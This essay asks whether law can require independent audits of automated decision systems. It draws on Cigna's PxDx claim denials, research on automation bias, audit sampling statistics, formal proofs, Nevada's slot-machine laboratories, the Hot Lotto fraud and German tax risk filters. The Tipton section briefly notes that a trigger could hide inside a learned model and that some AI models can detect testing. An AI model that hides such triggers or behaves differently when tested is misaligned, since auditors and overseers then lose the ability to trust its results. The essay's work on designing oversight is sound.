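# Can law require independent audits of AI decisions that no human can check one by one?

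## Why people cannot check every AI decision, and what an audit would check instead

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about individual people, such as whether an insurer pays for a blood test, whether a welfare office grants a benefit, or which applicants get an interview. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to derive their rules from past data. Many laws address the risk of error by requiring a person to review each decision or recommendation before or after it takes effect. Laws could instead require independent experts to examine the system itself and test its results against written standards.

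The first argument for audits is the number of staff that checking every decision would require. If a system makes 10 million decisions a year and a careful reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviews take about 833,000 hours. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,600 hours a year, so the operator would need about 520 reviewers. A large insurer or a national tax office could hire that many, but doing so would use up much of what the system saved. Five minutes is also short for a medical file, and at half an hour per case the operator would need more than 3,000 reviewers. The obvious option for an operator that must have a human in the process, but doesn't want to pay 3,000 of them, is to make each review less thorough.

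### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. For each test or treatment, Cigna listed the diagnoses it would pay for. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff. The medical directors signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 of them.

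The 300,000 denials therefore took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of more than 90 doctors for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) added that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence, that it covered about 50 low-cost procedures, that it ran only after patients had received treatment, and that its denials made up less than 1% of all claims. The company is probably right that PxDx wasn't AI. That may make the example more useful, because it shows that volume alone can make a review meaningless, even when the software is easy to understand.

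Even a small share of a large insurer's claims affects many people. One of them, a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test that Cigna refused to cover as not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is what the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. ProPublica also found a company document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

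Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in ProPublica that a congressional committee and the US Department of Labor had opened inquiries, and that a Cigna doctor said managers had pushed her to work too fast. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna's interpretation was given the benefit of the doubt. It allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator to proceed, but dismissed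 the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified specific enough plan terms.

At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure at trial. The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the proposed schedule for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action ran to March 2027.

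The Cigna case suggests that a better check would examine the company's records and its decisions about which tests to put on the PxDx list. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their standing to challenge the algorithm because a Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx had never been used on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. People usually can't tell which system decided their case or whether it worked properly, but someone with access to the operator's records can. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its staff estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Even a conscientious doctor who reviewed those denials one at a time would come too late to question the decision to add the test.

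### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives reasons to expect trouble even from reviewers who lack Cigna's financial motive to hurry. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and materials about particular government tools that call for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, those made with no human involvement, and many of these follow the European model by giving the person concerned a right to ask for human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

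A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to get round, since even nominal human involvement satisfies its wording. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this by counting a decision as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. But Green's main objection to all 41 documents is that they presuppose people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't. Much of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are grounds to doubt it. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where someone follows the machine despite contrary evidence. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often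 as they were.

Reviewers also err by overriding algorithms. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often decided more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations and training are common remedies, but explanations can raise people's trust in an algorithm's output when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green traces the difficulty of human review to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes, which is harder than doing the original task.

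Some evidence favors human review. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and some experiments found that people do better when they must make a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's. Green calls it an open question how good oversight could get. His studies date from 2021 or earlier, and a number of them used simulated decisions. They seem to show that nobody should presume human review works without testing it, but not that it cannot work. Even this weaker conclusion undercuts most of the 41 policies, because none of them required such a test before deployment.

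Green also objects that a human reviewer gives the people who chose the system someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief faulted the investigators, although the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show in writing that the use doesn't cross a line such as violating fundamental rights, that the decision doesn't depend heavily on individual discretion, that the algorithm is accurate and fair in tests, and that experiments show any human overseers can do what the agency expects of them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent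 before they use surveillance technology. His proposal would check the system instead of each decision, but it falls short of an independent audit because the agency would write the report on its own project.

### Dignity, mercy and the unusual case

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, and Green himself sets out the case for human discretion at length. Judges, teachers and social workers apply general policies to people whose circumstances the policies did not foresee, and many people think public decisions should respond to those circumstances. Some of the scholars he cites argue that justice to the individual requires human judgment wherever a decision depends on ethics or context. In experiments, people have also regarded evaluation by an algorithm as dehumanising.

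An audit that checks whether a program follows a rule cannot provide mercy, because mercy is a departure from the rule. If a claimant misses a filing deadline because of a death in the family, a correct program refuses the claim, and the auditor will record the refusal as correct. Such an audit also cannot give the claimant a hearing before someone who could change the outcome.

The argument does, however, support a real hearing for the people who need one, which 1.2 seconds of a doctor's attention does not provide. If 1% of the people behind 10 million decisions asked for reconsideration, and each got half an hour, the work would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 31 reviewers, which is affordable. But this depends on people asking, and Green points out that many of those harmed by a decision have neither the knowledge nor the means to do so. Cigna's own estimate that 5% of people would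 appeal a denial suggests how far an operator can count on people not appealing. For decisions that are mostly discretion, Green would keep the algorithm out or confine it to a role that research has shown to help. For the rest, a law could require both a route to a human and an audit of the system, because they serve different purposes.

### Auditing the system

The idea that outside experts should check the system instead of each output has no single source. One form is the software audit, in which people outside the team that built a system examine its code, data, design and controls. They can read the code, run it on inputs they choose, or write a second program from the published rule and compare the two programs' results on the same cases. If the results differ, one of the programs is wrong or the rule is ambiguous.

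Reading the code is the least informative of these. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code. With machine learning, the code reveals even less, because it contains the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. A person who has seen the rule may still not know whether the operator applied it in their case.

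Kroll and colleagues therefore wanted designers to build systems that can prove facts about their decisions to an overseer. Their first target was "procedural regularity", which means that the operator announced a set of rules and applied them in every case. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, an agency publishes a string of characters computed from its decision rule. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but the agency can't later produce a different rule that fits it. A second tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the agency show that the committed rule, applied to a person's data, yields the result that person received, without revealing the rule or the data. Kroll and colleagues worked through a redesign of the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants have good reason to ask whether the draw was honest.

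These tools are far more effective when the designer includes them from the start than when someone adds them later, so a law that relied on them would have to bind the designer as well as the auditor. Kroll and colleagues also make clear that regularity has limited value, because an operator can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency.

An outcome audit checks whether the rule has good effects by testing the decisions a system has produced, usually on a sample or in aggregate. The most developed version borrows from financial accounting. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who perform such audits, calls it the "criterion audit", in which an independent outside auditor evaluates whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. It can cover the software, the outcomes or the organisation's procedures, depending on what the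 law requires.

The audit depends on its criteria, the written standards, fixed in advance, that the auditor applies. Each criterion has to be concrete enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the audit can obtain. "An independent physician who reads the file agrees with the denial in at least 98% of sampled cases" is concrete enough, while "The system is fair" is not. The framework also calls for the criteria to be public, which lets readers see what passing means and gives a court something to review if someone challenges the audit.

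The choice of criterion can decide an audit's result. If an auditor checked whether each Cigna denial matched the company's published coverage policy, PxDx might well pass with almost no errors, going by Cigna's account of the software. Even the vitamin D case might pass, though it counts as an error under the physician criterion. Technical skill can't make up for the wrong criterion, so it matters a good deal whether the legislature, a regulator, the auditing profession or the company writes it.

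An independent auditor is one who neither built nor runs the system, and whose pay and prospects do not depend on the finding. The framework accepts auditors who have no contract with the audited company. It also accepts auditors whom the company pays for the audit, provided that strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. The second arrangement is normal in financial auditing, but it is more worrying because a company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Safeguards under discussion include banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select them.

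Auditors' access to the system also varies. In what the framework calls direct assessment, they run the tests themselves. In indirect verification, the company tests its own system and the auditors judge the evidence it submits. Indirect verification is cheaper for a firm with its own audit team but, by the framework's own account, gives less protection against rubber-stamping. Auditors could then approve test reports without reading them, which would repeat the problem of doctors approving denials unread.

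AI auditors could also adopt accountants' practice of stating how confident they are. "Reasonable" assurance is high but not absolute. "Limited" assurance is lower, with the auditor doing less work and typically reporting only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. A statute that requires an audit without naming an assurance level leaves open which level the audit will provide.

### A program that checks every output

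Because computers are cheap, an auditor might have a second program check all 10 million decisions instead of a sample. Suppose 1% of the decisions, or 100,000, are wrong, and the program flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. It would then flag 90,000 errors and 198,000 correct decisions. At five minutes each, people would need 24,000 hours to review those 288,000 cases, which would take 15 reviewers instead of the 520 needed for full review. The program would miss the other 10,000 errors.

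On those assumptions, the checking program is well worth using, but someone has to establish that it really catches 90% of the errors. If its developers trained it on the same data as the first system, it probably shares many of the same blind spots. If it caught only 10% of the errors, 90,000 wrong decisions would pass, but it would still raise around 208,000 flags, and the daily workload would look much the same. The flags do not show which catch rate is the true one. To find out, an auditor has to draw a random sample from the decisions the checker let through and have competent people judge them afresh, which is an outcome audit again. Adding a third program to check the second would raise the same question about the third. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom the criterion-audit framework cites, described this pattern among human auditors as a "regress of mistrust", in which each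 layer of checking has to be checked by another.

### What a mathematical proof can establish

The regress nearly stops with one kind of checking program. In formal verification, someone states a property that a program should have, then proves mathematically that the program has it for every input within a stated range. A separate program, the proof checker, goes through the proof line by line. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes the proof and makes mistakes, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The checker is short, and programmers have verified it. An auditor who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

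Formal proofs about software were rare until recently because they took years of expert effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A law on software audits could now require proofs in some cases where that would have been unreasonable five years ago.

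The proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. One can state that a program "does not crash" without knowing what the program is for, and the property means the same thing for a video decoder as for a benefits calculator.

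To prove that a decision is right, someone must first specify fully what "right" means. This is feasible for a tax formula or a rule of entitlement, because the statute is already close to a specification. It usually isn't feasible for a learned decision rule. Developers train a model to predict which applicants will do well in a job, or which patients need a scan, because nobody could write out the conditions. Auditors can still ask for proofs of partial properties, for example that a loan applicant's score never falls when income rises and all else stays equal, or that race is not among the inputs. These proofs are useful, but they don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, and a postcode can still act as a proxy for race when race is not an input.

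Kleppmann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to getting the specification right. PxDx is an example. Its matching rule was simple enough to specify, and a proof could have established that the software rejected every vitamin D test without a listed diagnosis. But that proof would not have answered the outside doctor's objection.

### What a random sample can establish

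When there is no specification to prove, auditors fall back on looking at results. Say that an auditor draws 3,000 of the 10 million decisions at random, has experts examine each one properly, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a single random decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 are right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001. So if the error rate were above 0.1%, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty, and the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

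Checking 3,000 cases at half an hour each takes only 1,500 hours, about one person's working year. But an error rate of 0.1% across 10 million decisions would mean 10,000 wrong decisions, and there could be that many even if the audit found no errors. To lower the bound to 0.01%, auditors would have to check 30,000 cases without finding an error, and a bound of one in a million would require roughly 3 million.

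An average error rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Suppose the system makes no errors for 99% of people but gets 10% of decisions wrong for the remaining 1%, who might be speakers of a minority language or patients with a rare disease. If each person gets one decision, that group has 100,000 members, and 10,000 of them receive a wrong one. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would include about 30 from the group, of which about three would be wrong. The auditor would report an error rate of around 0.1%, and about one time in twenty would find no errors at all. The system would therefore pass an audit that used any plausible limit on the overall error rate.

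Now let the auditor draw 3,000 cases from that group alone. About 300 will be wrong. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the auditor can say that the group's error rate lies between roughly 9% and 11%. The same amount of work, pointed at the right people, turns a result that looks like noise into one that no operator could explain away. (Some audits skip the judgment of individual cases altogether and compare how often different groups get a favourable result, as New York City's rules for hiring software do with impact ratios.)

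All of these figures hold only if the sample is random, which in practice means that the auditor, rather than the company, draws it from the complete log of decisions. They also depend on the experts recognising the errors they see. If the experts miss half, the bound from a clean sample doubles to 0.2%. Automation bias is as much a threat here as at Cigna, but an auditor can guard against it by hiding the machine's answer until the expert has recorded an independent one, which is seldom practical when someone has to review every output.

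It is harder to know which group to sample. A legislature can name obvious groups, such as those defined by sex, race or age, but it can't name in advance the people a particular system will fail, who may share only an unusual combination of codes in a database. Engineers who have audited the software and seen how it handles missing data, or which populations were scarce in its training set, can tell the statisticians auditing its outcomes where to draw the next 3,000 cases.

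## Gambling machines tested by independent laboratories

Nobody can tell from one spin whether a slot machine is fair, because a loss on a rigged machine looks exactly like a loss on a fair one. Checking every spin individually wouldn't help, however many reviewers there were. Gambling regulators therefore require someone to test the software before customers play it. Nevada adopted its current rules on gambling devices in 1989. Players can't do the testing themselves because, as the law review article *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (2002) points out, in most cases only the government can get the information needed to establish that a game is fair.

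A 2011 law required Nevada to register private testing laboratories, according to the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2012), but the state kept the final decision on each game. Since July 2024, the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which evaluates devices, has relied on the laboratories' results as much as possible, the law firm Lewis Roca reports.

### How Nevada approves a machine

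The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set out the usual steps for approving a gambling device. The manufacturer first takes the device to a registered laboratory, which reviews the source code, tests the device against the state's standards and signs its findings under penalty of perjury. The manufacturer then sends the Board its technical documents, including the mathematics of every paytable (the list of what each winning combination pays). Board staff check that the laboratory certified the device properly, and can also require a trial in a casino, normally for up to 180 days. In most cases the Board's chair then approves or refuses the device.

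The criteria are unusually exact. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires every wager to have a theoretical payback of at least 75% and allows only chance, skill or a mixture of the two to determine the outcome. It also bars a machine from changing how it works in response to what it has actually paid out, so a machine can't lower players' odds of winning after a run of large payouts.

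The manufacturer pays the laboratory a fee that the two negotiate. Nevada tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring laboratories and their staff from having a financial interest in any gambling manufacturer or casino and from helping to design the products. The Board approves each laboratory's test methods in advance, can enter its premises at any time, and can remove it from the register. An engineer who moves from a manufacturer to a laboratory may not inspect their former projects for a year. These conditions are stricter than a contractual promise of independence, though they don't show how often a laboratory misses something.

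### Testing the random numbers

The random number generator is the part of the program that picks the outcomes. Gaming Laboratories International, a private laboratory, examines it through source code review, statistical analysis of the output, and verification of the software (GLI, 2016).

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a chi-squared test of the random number generator at 95% confidence. Suppose a generator picks among ten equally likely symbols and the laboratory records 10,000 picks. Each symbol should come up about 1,000 times. For each symbol, the tester squares the difference between the actual count and 1,000, then divides by 1,000. The tester then adds up the ten results. A fair generator produces a total above 16.9 only 5% of the time, so a higher total counts as a failure.

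A generator that went through the ten symbols in order would score a perfect zero on this test, even though any player could predict the next symbol. Other tests check for patterns of that kind. *Software Random Number Generator*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, lists tests for runs and for correlation between successive numbers. But a software generator computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has both the program and the seed can predict the numbers, even if they pass every statistical test.

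Some standards therefore treat unpredictability as a separate requirement. A US federal gambling rule, reproduced as LegalFix's *Section 547.14*, requires that nobody can feasibly predict a random number generator's future outputs, even if they know its algorithm and all its past outputs. Nevada will require cryptographically secure software generators, which are designed to resist this kind of prediction, in machines it approves from January 2027.

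### Fingerprints of the approved version

Testing one program is of little use if the casino runs another. For each relevant file, the laboratory therefore records a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Nevada uses SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes. Changing even one character of the program will almost certainly change the hash.

The laboratory must also attest that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as the version it tested. Otherwise a manufacturer could show the reviewers compliant code and sell a program built from different code.

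When a gambling machine is switched on, it checks its programs against the approved versions and does not run any that fail. Games that run from a central server must repeat the check at least every 24 hours. Inspectors can also demand a digital fingerprint of the programs on the spot. These checks establish that the installed program is the one the laboratory certified, so they would not detect a rigged program if the laboratory had certified it.

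### Comparing actual with theoretical payouts

Regulators can also check the results. For machines that involve skill, Nevada requires the software to calculate its actual payback every 10,000 games and compare it with the theoretical figure. If the two differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row, the machine must stop. Ordinary slot machines don't have to do this check, but they must keep running totals of money wagered and paid out, so an inspector can make the same comparison.

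Suppose a simple machine costs $1 a game and pays $9 with a probability of one in ten, for a theoretical payback of 90%. Over 10,000 games it should average 1,000 wins, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30 wins. Those 30 wins are worth $270, or 2.7 points of the $10,000 wagered. A machine that works correctly will therefore miss 90% by more than 4 points in about 14% of such checks, which is too often to shut it down each time. The chance of it missing by that much in three given checks in a row is only about 0.3%.

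If someone alters the machine to pay back 80%, each check has a 99% chance of finding a gap of more than 4 points, and the machine has a 97% chance of stopping after its first 30,000 games. A smaller theft is harder to detect. If the machine pays back 88%, only about a quarter of the checks would find a gap that large. Over a million games, however, the standard deviation falls to about 0.27 points, so an inspector who reads the running totals would find a two-point shortfall that luck can't plausibly explain.

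### The Hot Lotto fraud

Several US states ran a game called Hot Lotto through the Multi-State Lottery Association, with a computer drawing the numbers. Eddie Tipton, the association's director of information security, used his position to rig draws in several states between 2005 and 2011. His job also included writing the program that picked the numbers, an official who worked on the case told A&E.

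Tipton's code made the program use an algorithm whose results he could predict, but only on May 27, November 23 and December 29, and only if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday and the draw took place after 8 p.m. According to an investigator's affidavit, reported in *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, all six prizes linked to Tipton came from draws on November 23 or December 29.

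From 2005 to 2011, the three dates fell on a Wednesday or Saturday only six times. A lottery with two draws a week holds about 730 in seven years, so the code could have affected fewer than 1% of them. A laboratory that generated a billion numbers on a Tuesday morning would have tested only the part of the program that wasn't rigged. Six draws are also far too few for a chi-squared test, and the numbers could look random to anyone who didn't have Tipton's formula. A payout check would also have missed the fraud, which affected who won the prizes but left their size as the rules prescribed.

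Outside experts had examined the equipment. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, quoted a report that someone had apparently altered the generator "after the machine had gone through a security audit", but that wording doesn't identify which files the auditors examined. If Tipton added his code after the audit, the auditors could not have found it, and only a later comparison of fingerprints would have exposed the change. If the code was already there, they could have found it by reading the source, provided they had the source for every file the machine loaded. The trade publication Security Affairs reported that the manipulation used a malicious DLL, a separate file that a main program calls on as it runs, so someone who read only the main program could easily have missed it.

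The association's own precautions depended heavily on Tipton, the man they needed to stop. He was responsible for building and programming the drawing computers, according to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016). People could enter the draw room only in pairs and on camera, but he had legitimate reasons to be there.

Forgrave recounts in *The man who cracked the lottery* that suspicion began when somebody tried to claim a $16.5 million jackpot from December 2010 without giving a name. Iowa does not pay anonymous winners. Artful Living reported that two years into the case, investigators had little except a shop's video of a hooded man buying the ticket. Investigators released the video in October 2014, nine years after the first rigged prize, and two or three people independently recognised Tipton by his voice.

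A jury convicted Tipton of fraud in 2015, before investigators had found the code. They later found the altered program on a computer used for a 2007 draw in Wisconsin, and when they ran it again, it produced the same winning numbers. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Tipton* (2017) reversed part of the earlier judgment over time limits for prosecution, but by then Tipton had a plea agreement covering several states. He admitted writing the code and received a sentence of up to 25 years, according to The Gazette (2017).

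Tipton wasn't the first insider to hide a trigger in gambling software. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board whose job was to find flaws in casino games, modified slot machines to pay out large sums when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. An ordinary test would be very unlikely to find that sequence. The obvious defence is to read the code, where someone looking for a condition such as "if the date is December 29" can at least see it. In a learned model, a similar condition could be spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules, and some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

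### Why AI decisions are harder to certify

Slot machines are easier to test than AI decisions because the paytable and the odds of each symbol fix the probability of every outcome, so a laboratory can compare the machine's results with an exact figure. No such figure exists for the share of job applicants a hiring model should reject, or the share of claims an insurer should deny. An auditor has to rely on expert judgment or comparisons between groups, and people can dispute both.

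The slot machine's program also stays the same between approvals, because any change to the part that determines wins and losses needs the Board's prior written consent. An operator could freeze a learned model too, since its parameters are a file whose fingerprint can be checked, but this would guarantee much less. A slot machine responds to wagers, button presses and its own random numbers, which change little from year to year. A hiring model responds to applicants, and if they change, a model that passed its audit last year may do badly this year even though its file is the same.

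Many operators would not want to freeze their models. A company that retrained its model every week would need 52 approvals a year under Nevada's rules. The Board charges at least $1,800 for each modified component, so the approvals would cost at least $93,600 a year before the laboratory's fees. A large company could afford that, but it would still have to wait for each approval before using the new version.

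Nevada has relaxed the rule for online gambling. Manufacturers can release updates with no regulatory impact, such as improvements to operating system performance, as soon as they notify the Board. Minor changes to regulated functions still need the Board's approval, but not a laboratory certificate in advance. In both cases the manufacturer has 180 days to submit the certificate, so customers may gamble for months on a version that no laboratory has tested. This seems tolerable when an update only changes a display, but retraining a model changes the decision rule, and nobody can tell from a list of changes which people will get a different decision.

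Nevada can also take a machine out of use. The Board's chair can revoke approval if a device doesn't work as certified, and the revocation stays in force while the manufacturer seeks a review. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305*, the Board can then order the casino to remove the device. A legislature could create the same power over AI systems, but using it would often be harder. A casino can do without one of its slot machines, but a welfare office that had to switch off its benefits software would still owe people their benefits.

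## Automated government decisions in Germany and the Netherlands

German tax law comes close to replacing human review with checks on the system. Since an amendment of July 2016, a tax office can assess a person's income tax without any official reading the return, as long as the software that clears returns meets four statutory conditions. The Netherlands Court of Audit took a different approach in 2022, testing nine algorithms inside government agencies against a framework it had already published.

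### How a German tax return can pass unread

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general statute on tax procedure, lets a tax office issue an assessment entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can supply a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. Otherwise, software termed a risk management system in section 88(5) determines whether an official handles the case.

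*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the Rhineland-Palatinate audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes the procedure. A filter searches each tax return for signs that the state might lose tax. If it finds none, the computer can issue the assessment without any official seeing what the return contains. If it finds one, such as a figure far from last year's, it produces a note for an official. Officials are normally supposed to deal only with these notes.

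Section 88(5) sets four minimum conditions for the system:

1. It must select enough cases at random for officials to check comprehensively.
2. Officials must examine whatever it flags.
3. Officials must be able to pull any case for a comprehensive check.
4. Someone must regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

The random selection probably matters most, because officials can find the errors the filter misses only by checking some of the returns it cleared. The third condition covers information an official has and the software lacks, for instance that a business claiming large losses seems to be thriving.

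The software was in use well before the conditions existed. Schmidt (2021), in *Automatic Data (Further) Processing by the German Tax Administration*, traces it to a 2007 agreement between the federal and state governments to develop common tax software. A 2008 law allowed the Finance Ministry to set the risk parameters by regulation, but it never did. In 2011 the ministry drafted a regulation that included random selection and periodic review, then dropped it after heavy criticism. Much of the draft reappeared in the 2016 amendment. Schmidt welcomes the change, which followed recommendations from the Federal Court of Audit and addressed a constitutional doubt about letting the administration run such systems without minimum standards set by parliament.

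Most German income tax assessments still involve an official. The fully automated share was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question (Bundesregierung, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025). The government gave no figures for individual states because it may not publish them without the states' consent. In Norway, computers already make most tax decisions about individuals, according to scholars cited in Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023).

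The German figure understates how much the filter decides. An official handles the other five-sixths of returns but normally looks only at the points the software has flagged, so an unflagged deduction can pass unread in those cases too.

### What officials did with the random sample

Tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. From the 2018 tax year, the state cut the share it selects at random from 3% to 2%, the rate in the other states. That is still about 26,000 returns a year. If officials checked 26,000 returns properly and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below roughly 0.012%, so the sample is large enough.

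The state's audit office investigated whether officials checked these returns comprehensively. It examined 1,164 assessments at the state tax authority and four tax offices, including 488 from the random selection. It found defects in 293 of the 488, or 60%. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. They had skipped simple checks, such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace, even where the entry looked doubtful. The auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between these supposedly comprehensive checks and ordinary cases in which officials only worked through the filter's notes.

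Some of the 293 assessments behind the 60% figure may have been correct, because Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz counted insufficient investigation as a defect as well as wrong results. Four offices also can't represent the whole country, although the auditors noted that their counterparts in Bavaria and Berlin had made similar findings.

Officials had set tax more than €184,000 too low and almost €9,000 too high, which means about 95% of the money in error favoured the taxpayer. People who have paid too little tax don't appeal, so a right to object would have exposed hardly any of these errors, however easy it was to use. This is a reason to have an audit even where appeals work well.

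The poor checks also undermined the fourth condition, the regular review. Joint working groups of the federal and state tax administrations carry out this review and decide, for example, whether to change a risk rule or cover a risk that the filter has missed. Most of the analyses they receive from the states draw on the random selection. If 10% of the returns the filter clears contain an error and officials find only one error in five, the working group will see an error rate of 2%. It may well conclude that the filter works well, because careless checks can produce the same low rate as a good filter.

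The auditors also found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the tax office had recorded the taxpayer's figures incorrectly in the filter's data, often under the wrong code. Because the filter looks for changes from one year to the next, recording a figure under a different code can prevent a valid comparison.

Part of the explanation is that nobody had defined a comprehensive check. The national guidance called only for a "deeper" one. The audit office wanted written rules, in effect audit criteria, requiring officials to consider every item however small the amount, ask for receipts, not accept an entry merely because it was plausible, and record their reasoning. The state tax authority replied that most of the files dated from before it had trained its staff, and that officials were now correcting more returns. It agreed to reconsider the instructions but refused to have managers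 countersign the random cases, because this didn't fit a national plan for sign-off.

Bavaria had a longer version of the same argument, recorded by its audit office, the ORH, in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). In 2022 the ORH reported that the system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, and the state parliament asked the government to fix them. The finance ministry considered special teams to check the quality of the random cases, but decided against them because no evidence from across the states showed that they helped. The ORH replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could have expected evidence from across the states. By November 2024 the ministry could cite training courses and a conference session for the responsible managers, and in June 2025 the ORH considered its concerns largely met. But the ORH reported no new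 examination of files, so nobody outside the ministry seems to have measured whether the checks improved.

Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *IT-Unterstützung für die Finanzämter weiter verbessern* (2020) described risk management for rental income as effective, though capable of improvement. *Die Finanzverwaltung und ihre Algorithmen* (Feldhaus, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the legal limits of these systems, cites a report by Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, that 95% of the cases some systems selected contained no errors. Whether that is a poor result depends on how many of all returns contain errors. If 1% do, these systems find errors five times as often as random selection would, but if 5% do, they are no better than random. Properly checking a random sample of returns would show the actual rate.

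### Secret rules, equal taxation and the courts

Section 88(5) forbids publishing details of the risk system where this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew, for example, that the filter ignored travel costs below €4,000, many would claim just under that amount. Feldhaus reports that some scholars want the administration to reveal almost nothing about how the systems work, while others warn of a "secret science". But taxpayers need some information to challenge a decision. Feldhaus cites a 2019 judgment in which the constitutional court of Saarland held that a person must not depend entirely on an authority's assurance that it has acted lawfully.

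Keeping the filter secret does limited harm to someone who receives a wrong assessment. That person can object and then sue, and the official and the judge can decide whether a deduction was lawful without knowing why the filter did or didn't flag it.

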